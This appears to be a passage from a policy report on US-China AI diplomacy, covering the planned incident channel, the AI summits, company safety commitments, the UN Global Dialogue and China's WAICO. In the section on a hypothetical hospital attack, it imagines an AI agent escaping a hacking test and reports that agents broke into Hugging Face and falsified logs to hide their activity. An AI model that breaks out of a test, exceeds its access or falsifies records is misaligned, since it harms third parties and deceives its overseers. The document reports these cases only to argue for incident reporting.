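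The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that the summit will take place on 14 and 15 December and that Trump told Fox News Xi will attend. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that Washington had stripped down the G20 agenda and saw the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

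Reuters expects the leaders to discuss planned tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce in Miami. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Neither report mentions AI on the agenda. Importers would notice at once if the truce lapsed, but the incident channel has no published starting date, so the two governments could put it off without missing a deadline.

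### Two accounts of the same agreements

The two governments published separate lists of what they had agreed in September. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its list the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. For Shenzhen, the American account comes from Bessent's television interview, and the Chinese account comes from a report by the state news agency Xinhua, relayed by Global Times (2026).

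| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange after September | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military AI at Shenzhen | Humans must always be involved in military decisions, and no major operation may begin without one | No mention of military decisions; Xi says AI must always remain under human control |

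The September accounts are nearly identical apart from the names. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, but the term does not appear in the Chinese text. The disagreement does little harm while everyone knows what the Americans mean, but it could cause trouble later because researchers normally reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the system involved was not capable enough to count.

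Bessent gave two different accounts of the Shenzhen understanding in the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a target. He also said that no major military operation should start without a human, which would let a drone choose a target once a commander had launched the operation. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Those plans fit much more easily with Bessent's second, narrower account.

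Xinhua's wording gives little support to either version. It has Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. This was one president's proposal, and he had said much the same at the White House eight weeks earlier, so the sentence would fit the Chinese account equally well if nobody in Shenzhen had mentioned the military. Bessent may still be right about what the presidents said to each other. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

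Trump's own remarks do not establish whether Beijing promised anything about military decisions. He told NBC that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety. Neither remark refers to weapons. If Beijing later denied making such a promise, Washington could cite only what American officials had said on television.

### The legal status of each outcome

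All of these outcomes are weak candidates for a legally binding agreement, which requires a shared intention to create obligations. At Woodside the presidents agreed that their officials would talk, but courts have been reluctant to find a legal duty to keep talking. The Geneva talks produced no text to assess. In Lima the presidents affirmed a need for human control, wording that governments usually use to express a common view, and neither account contained a clause on entry into force or disputes.

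The September texts come closest to a binding agreement because they record that the two sides "agreed to establish" a channel. The Doha minutes also recorded what the parties had agreed, but the ministers there signed a single document. Washington and Beijing issued separate lists under different names, and the White House called its version a fact sheet. A lawyer would find it hard to show that both governments meant to create legal obligations. The Shenzhen understanding is weaker still because it has no agreed text.

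Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen on the same day. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which the five main nuclear powers had jointly stated in January 2022. The three leaders also promised to support UN reform and to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. The newspaper's summary of the declaration does not mention AI, which Trump and Xi discussed in their own meeting.

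Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. A court would take the remark as a sign that at least one of the three had not meant to create obligations, which is enough to rule out a shared intention to do so. The remark does not settle the declaration's legal status, since nobody can force a great power to comply with most treaties either. It also gave other governments little reason to expect the declaration to change what any of the three does.

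### An AI agent disrupts a hospital

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the incident channel would probably deal with accidents that cause serious harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital by mistake. An example shows how much the two governments still have to decide. Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can break into computers, and the agent escapes from the test and locks the patient records of a hospital in Chengdu. Six things have to happen for Washington to warn Beijing and for the warning to help.

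1. The hospital reports that its systems have failed. A public rule covers this step, since Chinese regulations in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. The staff may have no idea that an AI agent is responsible.
2. The company discovers what its agent did. No public rule agreed between the two countries says how closely developers must watch their agents, or what records they must keep.
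3. The company tells the US government. There is no public rule for this at the national level. California requires large developers to report certain critical incidents to a state emergency office, which may pass the report to Washington but does not have to.
4. An official decides that the incident is serious enough to report to China. No public rule sets the threshold.
5. Someone contacts Beijing. No public rule says which office makes the call, which one answers, or how soon.
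6. The Chinese government acts on the warning. No public rule says whether it must reply, share evidence or wait before retaliating.

An AI company may be slow to learn what its agents have done. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI says it did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. A nine-day delay would be too long if the target were a hospital.

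California's law would not fill the gap. It gives companies up to fifteen days to report most incidents, but only one day if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. If the Chengdu hospital went back to paper records and nobody was harmed, the company might not have to report the incident on that ground. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that both governments would first need national rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also thought the channel would need technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutes.

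Public statements give few details about the later steps. The day after the September summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Almost eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The governments may have settled some of this privately, but a company could not prepare to follow a rule it had not seen.

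According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models. In the Chengdu example, though, the Chinese would know about the damage first and would want to ask Washington whether an American system had caused it. Neither government has said that it would have to answer. Without that obligation, the channel would work only when the country responsible had already found the problem and was willing to admit it.

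If the nationalities were reversed, the second step could fail altogether. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them on their own computers. If an agent built on one of them disabled a hospital in Ohio, the person running it might live in a third country and the Chinese developer might have no records of it, so Beijing might have nothing to report.

Even a prompt call would help only if the other government believed it. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks, but a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would also have good reason to call it an accident. A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the other side has noticed the damage, because an attacker would seldom give its victim time to respond. Technical evidence would also help, but logs detailed enough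 to prove an accident might reveal how the company's models work. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a crisis would depend on how well it protected such information.

### How chip controls affect the talks

The United States limits China's access to advanced chips partly to slow its progress in AI, and it also asks China to discuss limits on dangerous AI for the sake of safety. Chinese officials can see these as parts of one policy. This perception was the problem in Geneva, and the November 2026 rule raised it again.

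The rule closed a gap in earlier controls that had let Chinese companies rent time abroad on chips they could not buy. According to Reuters, Bessent told CNBC that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is still Nvidia's second-tier H200. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips.

China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new chip rule. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States had to take concrete steps to deal with the negative factors it had introduced. Yet Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting when the rule was three days old. He met Trump at the airport, and the two presidents discussed AI safety.

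This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Xi was hosting a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders and had strong reasons to avoid a public quarrel. China can also object by sending junior officials to the next working round, or by using the time to talk about chips, as it did in Geneva. The November round was therefore a better test than the summit of how the controls affect the talks.

Chip controls may also give China a reason to negotiate, since the talks are one of the few places where it can ask for relief. Some Americans worry that China will use the talks this way. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by emphasising how far behind it is. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cyber negotiations, both of which Washington now thinks put American companies at a disadvantage. Remler wants the administration to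 keep its expectations modest and tied to American interests.

Each government is suspicious of the other. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns to train their own models on the outputs of American ones, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them. Bessent has called Chinese models dangerous and says they are being used in cyberattacks. An American official who shared details of a safety test would have to consider whether those details might also help a Chinese company build a better model. The safest subjects for the dialogue are therefore those that require revealing little, such as contact points and a common form for reporting incidents.

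### Arguments for and against the dialogue

Supporters of the talks mostly defend them on modest grounds. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought that even a small agreement could support later ones. These aims are sensible for a forum that cannot compel anyone, but they are also easy to meet, so achieving them would reveal little about whether the dialogue had changed what either country does.

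Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more doubtful and thinks the small results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to accept limits. McGuire still sees some value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a way to reduce the risk that one side misreads the other. He and Sisson disagree mainly about what might follow the first small agreement, which she sees as something to build on, while he suspects there may not be much more to come.

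The record so far supports McGuire, though it is short. Three years after Woodside, the two governments were still preparing the kind of emergency line that Xi had seemed to want there. Some of the delay came from American elections and policy changes, so it is weak evidence of what China would accept. A working line also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

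The dialogue also depends heavily on Trump's view of regulation, which has shifted quickly. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, but in November he promised "joint guardrails". Around the same time, according to VOA, he repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chinese negotiators can't easily tell which position will last and have less reason to offer concessions if the American promise may change within weeks.

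These changes affect unofficial contacts less. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, describes an informal network of dialogues in which experts from think tanks and universities in both countries discuss the dangers of AI. Diplomats call such meetings Track Two. Brookings and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one since 2019, including while the governments had stopped talking. The experts can work out definitions and test ideas that officials might later adopt, but they cannot order a company to report an accident or promise that a ministry will answer the phone.

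The most useful step may not need an agreement. Either government could require its own AI companies to report serious incidents without waiting for the other, and would benefit from the reports even if the channel never opened. Without such reports, the officials on both ends of the channel might learn about an accident from the news. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. That is more ambitious, because testing takes time and each side would worry that the other was skipping it. Incident reporting would give a competitor much less of an advantage.

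## The AI summits and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

American and Chinese officials also meet in larger forums, where dozens of other governments have a say. Between November 2023 and February 2026, four international summits on AI each produced a declaration, and in July 2026 the United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. None of the declarations is legally binding. The United States and China both endorsed the first and the last, but of the two in between, each country joined one that the other did not. The best evidence that a summit changed behaviour is that several companies published safety policies just as a deadline set in Seoul arrived.

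### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two weeks before Biden and Xi met in Woodside. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their commitments were much looser. They agreed to identify shared risks, build "respective risk-based policies" and support safety research, while recognising that their approaches might differ. A government could honour all of this by carrying on with its existing plans. They also agreed to meet again in 2024, which was the easiest commitment to check, and they did.

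China endorsed the declaration but had no part in a more practical statement on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten technology companies and agreed that governments and developers should work together on testing models. This smaller group included the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea.

The second summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The United States was among the signatories, but China was not. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the main undertaking was to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. This was the closest any of the summits came to a common limit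 on AI. Governments hoped to have proposals ready to discuss before the next summit.

France and India chaired the third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, which had a much wider agenda. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists priorities that include avoiding market concentration, improving the future of work and making AI environmentally sustainable. China signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. According to ThePrint, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union accepted it. The two countries that refused gave different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Changing the text to satisfy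 one of them might well have made the other less willing to sign.

The Paris summit statement was clearly not a treaty. EU member states approved it by written procedure before the summit, and the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records this as "Approval of an NBI", where NBI is the EU's abbreviation for "non-binding instrument".

At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, Washington and Beijing once again endorsed the same declaration. Delegates expected it on a Friday, but it appeared only late on Saturday, when both governments had endorsed it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists its seven pillars, including wider access to AI resources, economic growth, and secure and trusted systems. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’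 AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contained no concrete commitments but drew attention to several voluntary initiatives, such as one to pool research capabilities. Companies also made new promises in New Delhi, but these concerned sharing anonymised data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

| Summit | Main declaration endorsed by | United States | China | What governments undertook |
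|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | To identify shared risks, build national policies and meet again |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | To identify thresholds of unacceptable risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | Yes | To promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | Nothing concrete; the text pointed to voluntary initiatives |

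The signatory totals for Paris and New Delhi rose after the summits closed. HRD counts 64 for Paris, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 for New Delhi. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### Did the declarations grow vaguer?

The declarations became vaguer about danger. The Bletchley declaration mentions catastrophic harm and models that escape human control. By New Delhi, governments were mainly presenting security as a way to build trust and increase the economic benefits of AI. The trend in what governments promised to do is less clear. The Bletchley declaration committed its signatories to almost nothing, so later summits had little to weaken. Governments promised more in Seoul, then less in Paris and New Delhi.

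The most specific declaration came from Seoul, where China did not sign. A smaller group of signatories cannot explain the difference, even though a text that 88 governments and organisations can accept has to offend none of them. Almost as many governments backed the Seoul ministers' text as signed at Bletchley, and they included India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Two other things changed between Seoul and Paris: Donald Trump replaced Biden, who had supported the earlier safety agenda, and the hosts chose broader themes. France wanted to attract investment, and India wanted to speak for developing countries, many of which care more about getting access to AI than about restraining the few companies at the frontier. With only four summits, nobody can separate these causes from the effect of having both rivals present.

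Governments also never delivered thresholds for unacceptable risk, the most demanding thing they had promised. Ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals to discuss by the Paris summit, but the Paris statement set no thresholds. Governments that had lost interest did not have to explain themselves, because the Seoul summit had named nobody to draft the thresholds and the next host could change the agenda.

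### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. They came from the United States, China, the Middle East, Europe and elsewhere, according to FE News. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to decide what level of severe risk from its models would be intolerable and to explain how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below that level, and to publish its policy by the Paris summit.

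Each company set its own thresholds, so two companies could build the same model and only one would have to stop. In the Seoul Declaration, national leaders only noted the commitments. No government committed to checking whether the companies kept them.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve had published a policy, according to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. None of the twelve was Chinese, although Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI had all signed. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, agreed to separate safety commitments under a Chinese industry association. They apparently found an international promise less attractive than a domestic one that their government's agencies had helped to organise.

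The figure of twelve out of twenty overstates what Seoul achieved, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies when they signed. The timing of the other companies' policies is better evidence of Seoul's effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several more published theirs in the first days of February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. They might have written policies eventually, but it is hard to believe that they would all have finished in the same fortnight without the Paris summit. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but did not produce one until August.

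A published policy may still promise very little. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria from safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how each company said it would identify, analyse and treat risks, and who inside the company was responsible. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 52%. Hardly any had quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified what would make them pause. The criteria are much stricter than the Seoul commitments, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its commitments, but it does suggest that they were easy to keep.

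The study assessed documents, and a company can write a good policy and ignore it. Conduct is harder to study from outside, but Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to for a different set of promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour, and the average was only a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, averaging 17%. Some of that may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, since a company with strong security has little reason to describe it publicly.

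Vague wording has also made breaches hard to prove. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without full details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. The companies had agreed to be transparent about how they carried out their promises, with exceptions for sensitive information, but had not agreed to publish a report on the day they released a model.

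The promise to stop development proved the hardest to keep. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for more powerful models. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and reports on the risks of the company's models.

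Nothing agreed in Seoul could assure Anthropic that OpenAI, Google or a Chinese developer would pause if it did. Whether the revision broke the Seoul commitment is arguable, because Anthropic had promised not to develop models beyond its thresholds but had kept the right to set them. Either way, the pledge did not hold once the company concluded that stopping would make it fall behind its competitors, even though a pledge to stop is meant to bind in that situation.

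Some governments have since made part of the Seoul promise compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Since January 2026, California has required its largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for breaches. A developer may still change its framework, even to a weaker one, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

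### The safety report and the institute network

The summits also produced a scientific report and a network of government institutes, and China takes part in only one of them. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, in which a large group of scientists led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. An interim edition came out before the Seoul summit, where states resolved to support future editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

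About thirty governments, including China, nominate experts to advise on the report. The United States supported the first full edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine. His team can finish a report without any government's consent to its findings, which is one reason the report survived the American withdrawal. But without that consent, no government is obliged to act on the findings.

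The institutes do more practical work. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), the EU and the same ten countries that had adopted the testing statement at Bletchley agreed to coordinate research on AI safety and praised the creation of public institutes for it. In November 2024 several of them, joined by Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members have since run joint tests on the same models to find out why their results differ. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in keeping with the US government's dislike of the word "safety".

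China is not a member. In February 2025, Chinese research bodies and universities presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. American and Chinese evaluators therefore have no regular multilateral forum for comparing results, though some know each other from academic work.

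With China excluded, the institutes cannot agree on a common test for dangerous models with the only country besides the United States that builds many of them. But if China joined, the other members might share less, because a detailed test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is partly a list of what such a person needs to know. Even the current members, mostly allies of the United States, exchange methods more readily than secrets. The summits produced general declarations for the rivals to sign together, while detailed technical cooperation took place among friendly countries.

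### The UN resolution and its military exclusion

The UN Global Dialogue is open to every member state. It grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly carried out part of the compact by creating the Global Dialogue and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The resolution passed without a vote, so the United States did not have to declare support or opposition.

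The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives both bodies modest roles. The Panel's forty members write one report a year, which must be useful to policymakers but may not prescribe policy. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, to discuss cooperation and share experience. It can't adopt rules, and its two co-chairs write up the discussion themselves.

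Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI. The negotiators tightened this limit during drafting. In the June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" appeared only in a description of the Global Digital Compact. By the 17 July draft, it applied to the resolution itself and all the activities of both bodies, and the Assembly kept that version. A note to the AI Action Summit's earlier *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) likewise confines it to civil uses, as with previous summits.

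The exclusion probably made the resolution easier to accept for governments that are building autonomous weapons. But it leaves the UN unable to discuss human control over the use of force, the subject on which American and Chinese leaders have come closest to an understanding. They and other governments discuss that in separate military forums. The line between civilian and military AI is also difficult to draw. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, complained at the opening in Geneva that AI crosses this line because the same models and chips have reached the battlefield, according to Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. The Dialogue could discuss a case in which a company's AI agent accidentally disabled a hospital, but not one in which an army used the same agent to do so deliberately.

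### The vote on the Scientific Panel

The United States had let the resolution pass, but it voted against appointing the Panel's members. Guterres recommended forty experts after an open call for applications, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay cast the other no vote, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, the Associated Press reported. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said her government would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian states might influence.

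The rules partly limit that influence. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can have the same nationality, and the Panel has two Americans and two Chinese. A scientist employed by a state institution may still hesitate to contradict it. Lovelace's worry about influence is easier to defend than her claim of overreach, because the Panel is not allowed to tell anyone what to do.

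The Panel, which Bengio leads with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise its findings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling these agents lag behind. The Panel also warned that policymakers may not have clear evidence of a danger until it is too late to act.

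Bengio and Ressa chose to make no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would turn the Panel from a source of evidence into a political actor. Their caution helps the Panel keep the trust of governments that disagree about regulation. It also means American and Chinese officials can accept the same figures on computing power, even if the Americans see a lead worth protecting and the Chinese see proof that export controls keep the technology in too few hands.

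### What happened in Geneva

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as co-chairs. Attendance figures vary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over sixty ministers. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation.

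The governments did not agree on what the meeting was for. In written comments sent beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, meaning help for countries to acquire computing power, skills and data. Most other groups put safety first. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares the statements that delegations made. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to AI grounded in human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan and Türkiye did not refer to human rights either, so the division does not simply follow the one between countries close to the United States and countries close to China.

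The scholars found just as little agreement on which forum should prevent AI from becoming a threat to peace. They think universal access to the technology is the subject most likely to produce commitments, because it fits the UN's work on development and came up repeatedly in statements. That is plausible, since access is closer to a coordination problem than limits on dangerous models are. A country that trains foreign engineers or shares a model doesn't usually expose itself to cheating, though it may still refuse to share its best technology with a rival.

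The two days produced a summary by the co-chairs. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw four areas of "emerging convergence", starting with the promise of AI for development and the persistent gaps between countries in infrastructure, data and skills. No government signed the summary, which let the co-chairs finish it without giving each delegation a veto but also lets any government disown any sentence in it. It is therefore weaker evidence of what states have accepted than even the vaguest summit declaration.

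The second session, in New York in May 2027, will be harder because its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. American objections will carry more weight than they did in Geneva once governments themselves have to agree on the wording. The resolution provides for annual meetings, but it names occasions only for 2026 and 2027 and allows the Assembly to reconsider both bodies during the review. Some participants in a Brookings discussion therefore thought that only one more meeting of the Dialogue was certain.

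Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told reporters in Geneva that groups of countries could protect children from harmful AI without waiting for all 193 members to agree on a common framework, much as coalitions have acted first on climate change. This would prevent the slowest members from delaying the others, but it would work less well for dangers from frontier models, where the slowest members might include one of the two countries that matter most.

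### The American objection and the Chinese case

American officials object to any international body governing AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the point in New Delhi in February 2026, just before his government endorsed the declaration there. Trump took the same position in Shenzhen in November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

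The objection is exaggerated as a description of the UN bodies, since a two-day discussion and an annual report control nothing. It is more persuasive as a warning about what the bodies might become, because even non-binding texts and voluntary standards can acquire legal weight. American companies lead the industry, so they have the most to lose if a majority of countries writes standards that suit others. A government with these fears would want to object early, while the bodies are still weak.

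The United States is comfortable with international AI agreements that it has largely drafted and that leave regulation to each country. In June 2026, at a summit of its Pax Silica initiative, it persuaded 34 other countries to sign a joint statement on a pro-growth "AI Opportunity Partnership". Ten more partners joined Pax Silica around the same time. The New Delhi declaration largely left regulation to each country, which helps explain why Washington could endorse it a day after denouncing global governance.

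Chinese leaders argue almost the reverse. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards and presented China as a partner for developing countries. He offered 5,000 AI training places over five years. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), he also opposed stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above others'. He was plainly thinking of American export controls.

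Many governments sincerely argue that most countries will live with the effects of AI without any say in how companies in California or Hangzhou build it. This argument also suits Beijing, because developing countries form a majority in the General Assembly and a rule against citing security to restrict technology would help China more than anyone else. China's support for global governance has not required it to accept limits on its own developers. It did not sign the Seoul statement, the only summit text that proposed common thresholds.

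### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has now founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it there. The United States is not a founder, but Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia are, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

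The agreement is more formal than anything the summits or the Dialogue have produced. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls it a treaty, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organisation as independent and intergovernmental. Governments commonly have to ratify such an agreement before it takes effect. Xinhua's report gives no date for entry into force and mentions no power to impose rules on members, but it describes broad aims, such as promoting cooperation and keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair.

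WAICO's treaty can be legally binding without limiting how members develop AI. It may only require them to maintain the organisation, pay for its staff and attend its meetings. China is also the only frontier AI power in WAICO, so even a strict safety rule would not bind American developers. The organisation is more likely to have influence through training, shared infrastructure and technical standards. If members adopted Chinese standards for testing and buying AI systems, Chinese companies could sell to them more easily, whether or not the systems were any safer.

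It is unclear whether WAICO competes with the UN. China Economic Review places it outside the UN system, but its founding agreement requires it to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023, and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. He may have hoped to draw the new organisation towards the UN. It would also have been hard for him to ignore WAICO, because China supports the UN's own dialogue and the United States does not.

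Smaller countries do not have to choose a side yet. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. In Shanghai, its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership. If either organisation began to require exclusive loyalty or burdensome rules, members like Kazakhstan could turn to the other.

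## Forums on military AI

The UN Global Dialogue may not discuss military AI, so governments discuss it elsewhere. Since 2023 they have held three summits on how armed forces should use AI, and dozens have joined a declaration that the United States drafted. In Geneva, government experts are working on rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. None of these efforts has yet produced a binding limit on an AI weapon. The United States and China last endorsed the same summit text in 2023. Both still belong to the Geneva forum, where either can block a rule.

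### The summits on responsible military use

The Netherlands and South Korea created the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 2,000 people attended the first, in The Hague in February 2023, including officials, military officers and company staff. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its "Call to Action", according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The two powers had little reason to refuse the text, which urged governments to use military AI responsibly and to write national policies for it.

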